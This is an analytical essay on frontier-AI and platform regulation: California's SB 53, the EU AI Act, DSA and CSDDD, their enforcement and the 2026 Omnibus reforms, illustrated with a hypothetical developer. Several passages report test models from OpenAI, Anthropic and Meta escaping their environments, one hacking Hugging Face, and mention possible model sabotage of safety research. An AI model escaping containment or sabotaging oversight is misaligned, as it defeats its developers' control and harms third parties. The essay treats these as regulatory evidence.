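SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers companies based on the models they train, but places some duties on the company as a whole. According to National Law Review, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also meets the law's $500 million revenue test.

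Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers have two further duties:

- They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect unreleased models from theft and organise safety decisions inside the company.
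- They must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says this is due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts the summaries of internal risk from the state's public records law, so the public does not see them. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest of the large developers.

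This is a hybrid, but it covers less of the company than it first appears to, because the summaries concern the internal use of "frontier models" and so depend on the same compute threshold. Suppose Pellworth trains an experimental model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then runs its research with a better, more efficient model trained with 4 × 10^25. SB 53 would apply to Pellworth because of the experiment, but Pellworth would not have to send the state a summary of the risks from the model it uses for research.

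California also made the threshold hard to change. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. A California State Assembly analysis records that lawmakers removed this power and instead told the Department of Technology to send them recommendations each year. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the legislature would then have to act on them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised the law for being hard to update. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the AI Act's threshold itself.

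### SB 53's first year

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days and that none of the incidents triggered the California law. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily.

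Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The threshold is high. A developer's loss of control over a model, for example, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have kept the original one.

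OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Constantin notes that OpenAI wanted to define a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that sabotaged OpenAI's own safety research.

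The escapes support Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that serious risks can arise inside a company before it sells anything. They are weaker evidence for the $1 billion trigger, since OpenAI is a large developer under almost any test. SB 53 did not cover the hack because lawmakers had defined an incident too narrowly, and an entity-based law with the same definition would not have covered it either.

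*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, is more positive about the law. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state checks what they say. It also calls the law a critical first step and says it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This assessment seems fair for the published frameworks but is less convincing for incidents, because the state had no right to a report on the most informative incident of the year.

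California now wants to go further. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) responded to the escapes and to apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations that followed, including state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Such a cap would regulate how a company does research, while a shutdown order would apply to a model, so the proposals would strengthen both parts of the hybrid.

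### The CSDDD as a law on frontier AI

The CSDDD covers more of a company's activities than SB 53, since it includes suppliers and applies whether or not the company has released a model. It also covers potential harm, so a supervisor could argue that weak security around a dangerous model threatens people's right to life. No court has tested that argument. The directive would cover the theft of an algorithm only if the theft could lead to a kind of harm it lists.

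The bigger problem is which companies it covers. The table compares four imaginary companies. Pellworth spends $3 billion a year on AI research, and its largest model is the one described earlier, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The start-up has trained an equally capable model with the same compute but spends far less than $1 billion a year.

| | AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test | SB 53 | CSDDD |
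|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pellworth, based in the US** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Pellworth, if based in Paris** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Fifty-person start-up** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **French supermarket chain with 200,000 employees and €50 billion in turnover** | No | No | No | Yes |

The CSDDD's staff and turnover thresholds make sense for a supply-chain law, since a supermarket chain buys from thousands of suppliers and can afford to check them. They are nearly useless for finding dangerous AI. Moving Pellworth's registered office to Paris would take the company out of the directive's scope without changing its models, security or research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test also uses size, but it at least measures spending on the activity that creates the risk.

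The directive also has no technical supervisor. National authorities will enforce it, and most of their cases will probably concern matters such as forced labour and pollution. The directive does not require Germany, for example, to hire people who can test a frontier model or investigate a theft of its parameters. Its duties do not start until July 2029. The CSDDD is therefore a poor law for controlling frontier AI risk, though it is much better suited to improving conditions for the labellers in Nairobi.

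### Replies from supporters of model-level law

Supporters of compute thresholds never thought they were perfect. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that it correlates closely with capability for a given type of model. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because the largest training runs are so expensive. The qualification "for a given type" matters because o1 was a new type of model. But the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold. Anthropic's figures are a good reason to use that power more often, though a weaker reason to stop regulating models.

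Spending thresholds can go out of date too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when progress came mainly from bigger training runs, governments could track the chips and energy companies needed and roughly predict what the next models would do. If companies can now make frontier models with less compute, a newcomer may be able to do so for far less than $1 billion, especially if it can copy published methods. The $1 billion threshold would then miss the newcomer while still covering Anthropic. This is the best reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan because it uses their own evidence about efficiency.

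Supporters of regulating the whole company answer the objection that a developer could split its research among several companies to keep each one below the spending threshold. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one, and with so few frontier developers, an attempt would be easy to spot.

They have fewer proposals for the case where dangerous capabilities spread to many small firms. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, and say that strict limits on owning powerful models might be needed but would threaten personal liberty. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate risks from models behind the frontier. The California Legislature raised the same problem in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose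 catastrophic risk and need another law.

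## The view that companies should not be left to manage these risks

Whether a law covers the model or the whole company, it usually leaves the developer to look for its own risks and choose how to reduce them. In *Risky business*, the legal scholars Griffin and Fornasari (2025) argue that the DSA and the CSDDD are both flawed because they put powerful companies in charge of defining and managing the risks those companies create. In their view, this protects corporate power and does little about the harm. They wrote about platforms and supply chains, before the 2026 amendments, but the AI Act's systemic-risk rules use much the same method.

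### Deference to profit

Large companies had risk departments long before the EU passed these laws. These departments practise enterprise risk management, which began as a way to protect a company's own business. They look for the most profitable balance between the cost of a harm and the cost of preventing it, so they almost never aim to reduce a risk to zero. Griffin and Fornasari expect this approach to persist when lawmakers add human rights or elections to the list of risks, especially because Article 7 of the CSDDD requires companies to build due diligence into their existing risk systems.

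Suppose Pellworth's risk team finds that the chatbot's memory makes some lonely teenagers dependent on it, and also keeps users on the service longer. The team might propose a reminder to take a break. It is much less likely to propose removing the memory, because its job is to deal with problems that come up as Pellworth pursues its goals, not to review those goals.

Both laws encourage companies to consult the people affected. But a company has more reason to listen to people who can hurt its business, such as wealthy customers or groups with good press contacts, than to the labellers in Nairobi. The regulator has to decide whether the company's approach rests on a defensible reading of the law, and can't simply substitute a better plan.

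Almost any law short of a ban assumes that an activity may continue, so this part of the argument shows that there is a bias but not how large it is.

### Technical answers to political questions

The DSA requires the largest platforms to protect "civic discourse", but Griffin and Fornasari point out that people don't agree on what is bad for it in the way they agree that nuclear accidents are bad. The CSDDD raises a similar problem, since someone has to decide how much more shoppers in rich countries should pay so that workers in poor ones can earn more. Experts can estimate the effects of each option, but choosing between them is a political decision.

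If Pellworth's chatbot refuses to summarise an extreme party's manifesto, some voters will say it is protecting the election and others will say it is interfering. If Pellworth hired consultants to score the chatbot's answers for "election safety", whoever designed the score would largely settle the dispute, probably without any voter noticing.

Treating such disputes as technical also favours people who can pay for evidence. Many campaign groups cannot afford a scientific study or a human rights lawyer. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes how academics, consultants and data scientists produce the knowledge about risk that political actors rely on, which gives these professionals some influence over what counts as a problem.

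### Harm that seems to come from outsiders

Companies would usually rather blame harm on other people. Griffin and Fornasari say that Google and Meta, in their first DSA risk assessments, wrote heavily about "bad actors" they had to guard against. Griffin and Fornasari cite one report from each company and do not count how often each explanation appears, so their evidence only illustrates the tendency. Article 34 of the DSA expressly covers risks from the design of the service, so a company that blames only its users has left out part of what the law requires.

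In supply chains, the supplier is the outsider. A large buyer may write good labour standards into a contract and then set a price or deadline that makes them impossible to meet. If each of the 900 workers in Nairobi can label 400 images a day, together they can label 1.8 million in a five-day week. If Pellworth orders 2.7 million a week and its contract bans overtime, the contractor will have to either fall short of the order or break the overtime ban, and Pellworth may record this in its risk report as supplier misconduct.

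Griffin and Fornasari say the CSDDD mentions pricing only in its recitals and creates no concrete duty to change it. This is slightly too harsh, because Article 10 requires companies to change their purchasing practices where relevant. Still, the directive sets no minimum price and leaves Pellworth to judge first what is relevant.

### Procedure over results

Scholars call this style of law meta-regulation. The authorities require a company to set its own standards and build internal controls to enforce them, and then they check the controls. They do not write detailed rules about outcomes.

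The clearest duties in such a law concern procedure, such as producing an assessment every year, while duties about results use words like "reasonable". A regulator can easily prove that a document is missing, but to challenge a result it has to show that the company's choice was clearly unreasonable. Griffin and Fornasari therefore expect regulators to concentrate on procedure, as courts did in early cases under France's due diligence law.

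They expect the same of companies. "Ceremonial compliance" means following procedures that signal concern without changing what the company does. Compliance staff find it easier to write a new policy or checklist than to persuade executives to give up revenue. Auditors tend to check whether a company followed its own policies, because they would rather not decide what a vague law means.

Even a precise number can make a company's compliance look better than it is. Suppose Pellworth reports that it corrects 98% of the harmful answers that users flag. If users flag only 2% of harmful answers, Pellworth corrects just under 2% of all harmful answers (0.98 × 0.02), yet an auditor could truthfully confirm the 98% figure.

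### Weak grounds for legal challenge

A company can challenge any Commission decision in court. Griffin and Fornasari argue that the company needs only one defensible reading of the law, while the Commission must show that the company's measures fail under every defensible reading. They expect officials to choose cases they are likely to win and to rely on informal pressure, which is hard for outsiders to contest.

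Users have even fewer legal options, because lawyers generally consider Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA too imprecise to give individuals enforceable rights. If a platform refuses to give a researcher data, the researcher could ask a court to rule that a topic counts as a systemic risk, but the ruling would not settle what the platform must do about that risk.

Griffin and Fornasari end with a prediction: where enforcement succeeds, it will mostly rest on cautious, business-friendly readings of the law.

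### The DSA's enforcement record

The CSDDD has no enforcement record yet, but the DSA has a growing one. The table draws mainly on the European Commission's list of its actions. It leaves out preliminary findings that have since led to a fine, and those that concerned only transparency or complaint handling.

| Date | Service | What the Commission objected to | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
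| August 2024 | TikTok Lite | No risk assessment before launch | No fine; TikTok withdrew the rewards programme |
| December 2025 | X | Three transparency breaches, outside Articles 34 and 35 | €120 million fine; action plan accepted |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design, such as infinite scroll and autoplay | Preliminary |
| March 2026 | Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos | Poor assessments; age checks that rely on the user's word | Preliminary |
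| April 2026 | Facebook, Instagram | Poor assessment of the risk to children under 13, who could still get in | Preliminary |
| May 2026 | Temu | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products | €200 million fine; action plan accepted |
| July 2026 | Facebook, Instagram | Addictive design | Preliminary |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Poor assessment and inadequate mitigation | €550 million fine; action plan due in October |
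| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Poor assessment and mitigation of "rabbit holes" | Preliminary |
| November 2026 | Temu | Inadequate mitigation | Preliminary |
| December 2026 | Facebook, Instagram | Poor assessment and mitigation of scam advertisements | Preliminary |

TikTok Lite was a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April 2024 because TikTok had launched it without a risk assessment. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later and then made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. Of the cases listed, this one was the most purely procedural, and it also brought the clearest change to a service. Griffin and Fornasari use it to show that regulators prefer to pursue procedural breaches, but they concede in a footnote that officials seem to have used the missing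 assessment to push for a real change, mainly out of concern for children's mental health.

X received the first fine under the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists the breaches as a paid "blue checkmark" that deceived users, an unreliable archive of advertisements, and a breach concerning researchers' access to data. The decision did not concern risk management. X later submitted a plan on advertising and data access. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, reports that the European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, thought some of the measures were insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan after X clarified it.

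### Poor assessments and inadequate mitigation

The Commission relied heavily on defects in Temu's 2024 risk assessment when it fined the online marketplace, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff in *The Commission takes the lead*. Temu had used general information about online shopping and had not properly examined whether its own recommendations promoted illegal goods. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), writes that the Commission treated this as a particularly serious breach because so much of the DSA depends on risk assessment.

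So the Commission judged the quality of the analysis, not just whether it existed, but did not yet decide whether Temu had done enough about the goods. Temu's action plan, which the Commission accepted on 26 October, is also largely further analysis. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes a new risk analysis with "reliable metrics" and studies of Temu's moderation and recommendations. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. This looks very much like the procedural remedy that Griffin and Fornasari would expect.

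Three weeks later, however, the Commission went further in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, criticising Temu's actual practices, including ineffective product checks, weak moderation and an ineffective system for punishing sellers.

AliExpress is the first company that the Commission has fined for inadequate mitigation. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, reports that the company judged its moderation by a single flattering metric, while its own tests showed counterfeit clothes and unsafe toys staying online for weeks after someone flagged them. Its recommendations promoted illegal products to shoppers, and it did not enforce its own penalties against sellers. AliExpress told the Associated Press that the fine was disproportionate and did not take into account improvements it had made (Corder 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro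 fine*). The Commission is not due to decide on the company's action plan until about 20 December, so it is too early to credit the fine with any change.

These cases count against the prediction that regulators would stick to procedure, but they fit the prediction about cautious cases better. Few people defend the sale of dangerous toys, so the Commission did not have to settle a political dispute or question whether a marketplace should exist.

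The November findings against TikTok are bolder. The more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the main feed recommends. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that a Commission official told journalists the investigation was "addressing a business model". TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own assessments, but the Commission found that it had neither analysed them properly nor put suitable safeguards in place. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the findings also matter for other large platforms with similar feeds.

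If the Commission confirms these findings and the courts uphold them, they will be strong evidence against Griffin and Fornasari's view, because the alleged harm comes from TikTok's central product and not from outsiders. The findings are still preliminary, and TikTok can contest them.

A court has already rejected one attempt to narrow the DSA. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, describes a case about whether online marketplaces can create systemic risk even though, unlike banks, they do not depend on one another. The court held that their independence did not matter because the DSA concerns risks to society as a whole. The ruling makes it harder to deny that a risk is systemic, but it does not settle how much a company must do about it.

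### What the published assessments missed

Meta's case is the best evidence of ceremonial compliance. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements that people in the EU saw billions of times. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram. The yearly independent audits evidently did not solve the problem.

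According to Jahangir, the second annual report of the European Board for Digital Services found that outsiders consistently identified risks that large platforms' own assessments had missed. The Commission compared AliExpress's 2023 and 2024 assessments with internal data, information from third parties and its own investigations, as the Spanish documentation centre CDE Almería explains.

Close readings like these can show that an assessment was poor, but they are a bad guide to the average assessment because the Commission chose to investigate these companies. Sarah K (2026) is more hopeful in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The article argues that the Commission now expects companies to use independent research, and cites the Commission's description of Meta's assessment of under-13s as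 "incomplete and arbitrary". The two views are compatible, because companies may have written weak assessments for years and the Commission may now be making that more expensive.

### Why regulators rely on companies

Defenders of these laws reply that regulators do not know enough to write detailed rules. Griffin and Fornasari themselves describe the argument that a company understands its own systems better than officials do, so one uniform standard could be both costly and ineffective. A general duty to assess new features covered TikTok Lite's rewards, although no official could have written a rule about them before TikTok invented them.

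Regulators can also tighten the standard as they learn. The Commission considered that DSA enforcement was at an early stage when it set AliExpress's fine, so later fines could be higher. It has begun to use its guidelines on protecting minors as a benchmark. In Meta's case, it started from a vague duty and now suggests specific measures, such as verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks.

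This is a good reason to begin with general duties, but a weaker reason to rely on them indefinitely. If the Commission knows that verification reduces scams, lawmakers could require it of every large platform, so that officials don't have to argue the point with each one. Learning case by case is also slow. The Commission fined AliExpress 28 months after opening proceedings, and its findings on Meta's scam advertisements took 31 months and are still preliminary.

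Griffin and Fornasari call for structural economic reform rather than simply strengthening the two laws, but they do not draft a rule that could replace Article 34. Until someone does, combining a general duty for new risks with fixed rules for familiar ones seems better.

### How far the criticism applies to the AI Act

The DSA and the AI Act share the idea of "systemic risk", which I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog, describes as new to EU digital law. The worry about deferring to companies applies here almost unchanged. Pellworth largely sets its own threshold for holding a model back, and it has an obvious reason to decide that its model is safe enough if a rival is about to release a better one.

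The complaint about political disputes is weaker here, because nearly everyone agrees that a model should not help terrorists make a virus. But deciding how much of that risk to accept in return for a better research tool is still a political choice, and the developer is the first to make it.

Pellworth could also blame a biological attack on a bad actor, but would find it much harder to blame one if its own model escaped during a test, as two of OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

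The AI Office has one procedural advantage, which is that it can test the model itself. But its evaluation unit is small, and experts still disagree about which tests are reliable, so a developer could easily find grounds to defend its own method in court. The disagreement also strengthens the case for general duties, since a detailed rule written today might require the wrong test. The AI Office's enforcement powers are too new to have produced a record like the DSA's against which to check these points. The DSA may provide some evidence sooner, because the Commission has been investigating X's chatbot, Grok, since January 2026, and ChatGPT will soon come under the DSA's strictest rules.

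Some parts of the AI Act leave companies far less discretion. The Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and it requires Pellworth to mark the images its chatbot generates, even if Pellworth considers unmarked images an acceptable risk.

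## The view that the EU has too many overlapping duties

Business groups complain that several laws require the same company to carry out similar assessments, on different timetables and for different authorities. This complaint strongly influenced the EU's 2026 amendments. Griffin and Fornasari, by contrast, think these laws leave companies too much freedom.

Suppose Pellworth wants its chatbot to remember what users tell it about their health. The DSA would probably require a risk assessment before launch, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, would probably require another. If Pellworth retrains its model for this feature, it may also have to update its risk assessment under the AI Act. From July 2029 the feature will also come under the CSDDD as part of the company's own operations, and a breach of users' privacy could count as an adverse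 impact. Pellworth might then have to explain the same feature to the Commission's DSA staff, the AI Office, data protection authorities and the German CSDDD supervisor.

### What industry wants

DOT Europe, a trade association for digital companies, lists such overlaps in *Streamlining the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025), based on a questionnaire to its members. One complaint is about risk assessments. Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest services to consider privacy and discrimination, and the GDPR and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require assessments that cover some of the same issues.

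Another complaint is that a company may have several supervisors. In Germany, a company that uses sensitive personal data to check a high-risk AI system for bias would probably answer to the Federal Network Agency under the AI Act and to a data protection authority under the GDPR.

Many of the proposed remedies are modest. DOT Europe wants official guidelines on risk assessments, a single platform for reporting incidents, and permission to reuse some documents under a second law. But it also wants two changes that would lighten the rules even where duties don't overlap: a less rigid standard for the DSA's yearly audits, and a legal duty on all regulators to consider competitiveness, innovation and growth.

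The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2026) has a much longer list of almost 140 burdens in 10 policy areas. Such lists are good evidence of what companies find annoying, but weaker evidence that a rule is unnecessary, since the companies that must obey it have an interest in saying so.

### The study for the European Parliament

Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) gave a more independent assessment in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the Parliament's industry committee. They compared the AI Act with eight other digital laws and the EU's general framework for product safety, and found that many of the duties make sense separately but together cause duplication and confusion. Start-ups may suffer more than multinationals, which can better afford compliance staff.

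They find only limited overlap between the AI Act and the DSA. If a platform uses another company's AI system, the two laws give it different duties. If it provides the system itself, the risk assessments can overlap when the system is high-risk, but the AI on platforms and search engines is rarely high-risk. The main remaining overlap arises when a company offers a very large platform or search engine and its own systemic-risk AI model as a single service.

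Graux and colleagues thought this case was possible but still uncommon. They noted that when Google's search engine shows an answer written by Gemini, Google's own model, this does not automatically mean that Google is providing a general-purpose model to the public. They called the overlap in risk management "very narrow" but warned that its effects could be significant where it did occur.

ChatGPT's designation in August 2026 makes this conclusion look dated. OpenAI both trains the models and runs the designated service, as Pellworth does in the example. The overlap still covers few companies, because few of the 28 designated services belong to a developer of frontier models, but it is much broader when measured by users.

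The Commission reached a similarly mixed conclusion in November 2025, when it compared the DSA with more than fifty other laws. According to MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem*, the Commission found that most of these laws work well alongside the DSA, but that the AI Act was among those most often linked to overlaps or ambiguities. The problem areas included recommendation systems and content moderation.

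The CSDDD is absent from both DOT Europe's list of laws and the Parliament study, which covered only digital legislation. The best evidence of duplication therefore concerns digital laws, but the EU made its deepest cuts to the CSDDD, a law on supply chains. The CSDDD may still overlap with other laws.

Graux and colleagues recommend starting with joint guidance from the authorities, and letting one assessment count towards another where the two overlap. For the long term, they imagine broad rules for all digital products, with no separate AI Act and preferably one digital regulator per country. They admit this is naive for the short or even medium term.

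### What compliance costs

Supporters of Omnibus I relied heavily on cost. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated what EU companies would spend each year under the original CSDDD:

| Type of EU company | Number | Yearly cost per company | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, with over €5 billion in turnover | 300 | €480,000 | €145 million |
| Subsidiaries that share the work with a parent | 2,400 | €19,500 | €47 million |
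| Others | 3,300 | €39,000 | €130 million |

The total is about €320 million a year, or €400 million adjusted for inflation. Commission staff estimated these costs rather than measuring them. They took figures from the original impact assessment, reduced them by 25% because companies may deal with their worst risks first, and halved the result for subsidiaries.

They then estimated the savings from the February 2025 proposal. They assumed that concentrating on direct suppliers would halve the cost, and that checking every five years instead of every year would cut the rest by 60%:

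€400 million × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = €80 million

The saving is therefore €320 million a year. Both percentages are assumptions that the staff considered reasonable, and a small change in either would shift the result by tens of millions of euros.

The estimates also cover only procedure, such as mapping suppliers and tracking problems, and leave out the cost of fixing what a company finds. If Pellworth discovered that its deadlines forced labellers in Nairobi to work illegal overtime, the figures would not include the cost of hiring more workers. The Commission argued that some of this spending would pay for itself and that companies would eventually face part of it anyway.

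The procedural cost is small for a company of Pellworth's size. Even at the highest rate, adjusted for inflation, Pellworth would pay about €600,000 a year, or 0.03% of its €2 billion in EU revenue. A contractor that has to answer questionnaires from many large customers may struggle more with the burden, but the Commission did not quantify such indirect costs.

The official savings estimate does not apply to the law the EU finally adopted, because lawmakers largely dropped the focus on direct suppliers and instead removed most companies from the law's scope. The 300 largest companies account for about 45% of the estimated yearly cost, and most of them probably remain in scope. Even if every other company had been removed, the yearly cost would have fallen by only about 55%.

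Estimates for the other reforms are also forecasts. The European Commission expects its digital package to save €1.2 billion a year in administrative costs. RegWatchEurope, a network of national bodies that scrutinise the cost of regulation, puts the expected saving from all ten 2025 simplification packages at €11.9 billion a year. These estimates may prove right, but they cannot show how much of the saving comes from ending duplication and how much from requiring less.

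### How Omnibus I became law

The original CSDDD entered into force in July 2024. Four months later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced plans to reopen it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)* (2026) describes what happened next.

The Commission published its proposal on 26 February 2025. EU lawmakers first passed a short "stop-the-clock" law, in force from April, which postponed the CSDDD by a year while they negotiated its content. In June, member state governments proposed exempting many more companies.

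The Parliament found it harder to agree. Its legal affairs committee approved a compromise in October, but the full Parliament refused to negotiate on that text. On 13 November it adopted a different position by 382 votes to 249, with 13 abstentions, after the centre-right European People's Party voted with the far right. This position limited the law to fewer companies but restored due diligence across the whole chain of activities.

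Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December, and the Parliament approved it eight days later. Member states gave their final approval on 24 February 2026. The EU published the directive on 26 February, exactly a year after the proposal, and it entered into force on 18 March, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

SOMO counts 2,907 companies under the new thresholds, belonging to 1,447 corporate groups. A third of those groups are based outside the EU, leaving about 965 European groups. SOMO counted just under 3,400 European groups under the original law, so the number fell by roughly 72%, close to the estimated 70% cut in the law's scope.

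Omnibus I also deleted the duty to adopt a climate transition plan and the EU-wide civil liability rules. The core duty to look for harm throughout the chain of activities largely remains for companies still in scope.

### How the AI Omnibus became law

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package on digital laws. Negotiators handled the AI changes separately because the original deadline for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Talks broke down in April, but Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) records a deal on 7 May. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

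The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that technical standards for high-risk systems were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those systems. This is a reasonable argument for delay, since companies cannot easily follow standards that do not exist, but it has little to do with overlap.

The effect of the delay can last well beyond the new dates, December 2027 and August 2028. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can usually keep selling that type of system without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside most of the high-risk rules for years. Systems for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act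 Update* (2026).

The AI Omnibus eased some other duties. For example, companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the Act previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. But lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems that could foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards, so Pellworth has had to check its chatbot against it since 2 December 2026.

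The systemic-risk duties for models stayed in place, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them in August 2026 as planned.

### The rest of the digital package

The Commission's other proposal in the package would amend the GDPR and several laws on data, online privacy and cybersecurity. According to White & Case, these changes were still under negotiation after the AI Omnibus entered into force in late July 2026.

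One part of the proposal does address duplication. Companies would report cybersecurity incidents through a single entry point, which would pass each report to the right authorities. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* lists as examples reports under the GDPR, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and a law on the digital resilience of financial firms. The single entry point could save Pellworth work if hackers stole its users' data. The examples do not include the AI Act's reports on serious incidents involving models, so Pellworth might still have to report the same attack separately to the AI Office.

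The changes to privacy law are more controversial. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a compromise among governments that removed several of the changes it considered most dangerous, but still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole proposal. A study for the Parliament's internal market committee found that the Commission's changes tended to weaken data protection and AI supervision, according to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of "deregulation"*.

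The Commission also ran a "digital fitness check", a review of digital law, from November 2025 to March 2026, according to Mondaq (2026). DOT Europe had hoped the review would address some of the overlaps on its list.

### Objections to the reforms

Civil society groups argue that the EU used the word "simplification" for a large reduction in protection. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also rejects the idea that Europe must choose between sustainability and competitiveness. It points out that more than 200 companies and investors, including Allianz, H&M and Nestlé, asked the EU not to weaken its sustainability rules. Their request doesn't show what most companies wanted, but large firms that had already prepared for the CSDDD had a commercial reason to want it to cover their competitors too.

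Critics also said the Commission's first proposal would have made due diligence less effective without making it simpler. Germany's supply chain law already focused on direct suppliers, and critics said this had encouraged box-ticking. Under a similar rule, Pellworth could have asked the contractor in Nairobi detailed questions and the smaller firm in Kampala few, even if conditions at the smaller firm were worse. Lawmakers accepted much of this criticism when they kept due diligence across the whole chain.

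Eight civil society organisations also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, about how the Commission had prepared Omnibus I. Under its own "Better Regulation" rules, the Commission normally consults the public and assesses likely effects before proposing a major law. It skipped both steps because it considered the proposal urgent.

The European Ombudsman examined this complaint together with two others, about laws on farming and migrant smuggling. Her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) concluded that the shortcomings in the three cases, taken together, amounted to maladministration. For Omnibus I, the Commission had given its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the proposal. It had also failed to seek a broad and balanced range of outside views.

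In its defence, the Commission said that postponing the CSDDD would not have been enough, because companies would have faced longer uncertainty about its content. It also said that its staff document built on the original impact assessment. The complainants rejected these arguments in ClientEarth's *Comments on the Commission's reply* (2025). The second argument is particularly weak, because the original assessment could help to estimate the cost of the existing law but could not show how many people would lose protection under a proposal that did not yet exist.

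The Commission has since agreed to record and explain its reasons when it skips these steps. In April 2026 it listed the factors that can make a proposal urgent, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". That phrase could cover almost anything the Commission's leaders want to do quickly. The Ombudsman closed the case in June 2026 but will monitor what the Commission does.

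Her finding should worry supporters of simplification, because the missing impact assessment is one reason the evidence on costs is so thin. The finding does not invalidate Omnibus I or prove that its content is wrong. RegWatchEurope, which exists to keep regulatory costs down, also wants a stricter definition of urgency.

### Whether the reforms removed any overlap

The AI Omnibus removed some duplication, mostly between the AI Act and other product-safety laws. Machinery makers, for example, will follow AI requirements in the machinery rules instead of the Act's full set of high-risk duties. The Commission can also limit AI Act duties where certain other product laws provide equivalent protection. Neither change affects Pellworth, which makes no such products.

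The effect on the three laws that do cover Pellworth is much smaller:

| Laws | Possible duplication at Pellworth | Effect of the 2026 reforms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and DSA | Assessing the model, then the chatbot built on it | The Commission supervises the chatbot under both laws, but both assessments remain |
| AI Act and CSDDD | Assessing whether the model endangers people's lives | None while both laws apply |
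| DSA and CSDDD | Assessing harm to users' rights | None while both laws apply |

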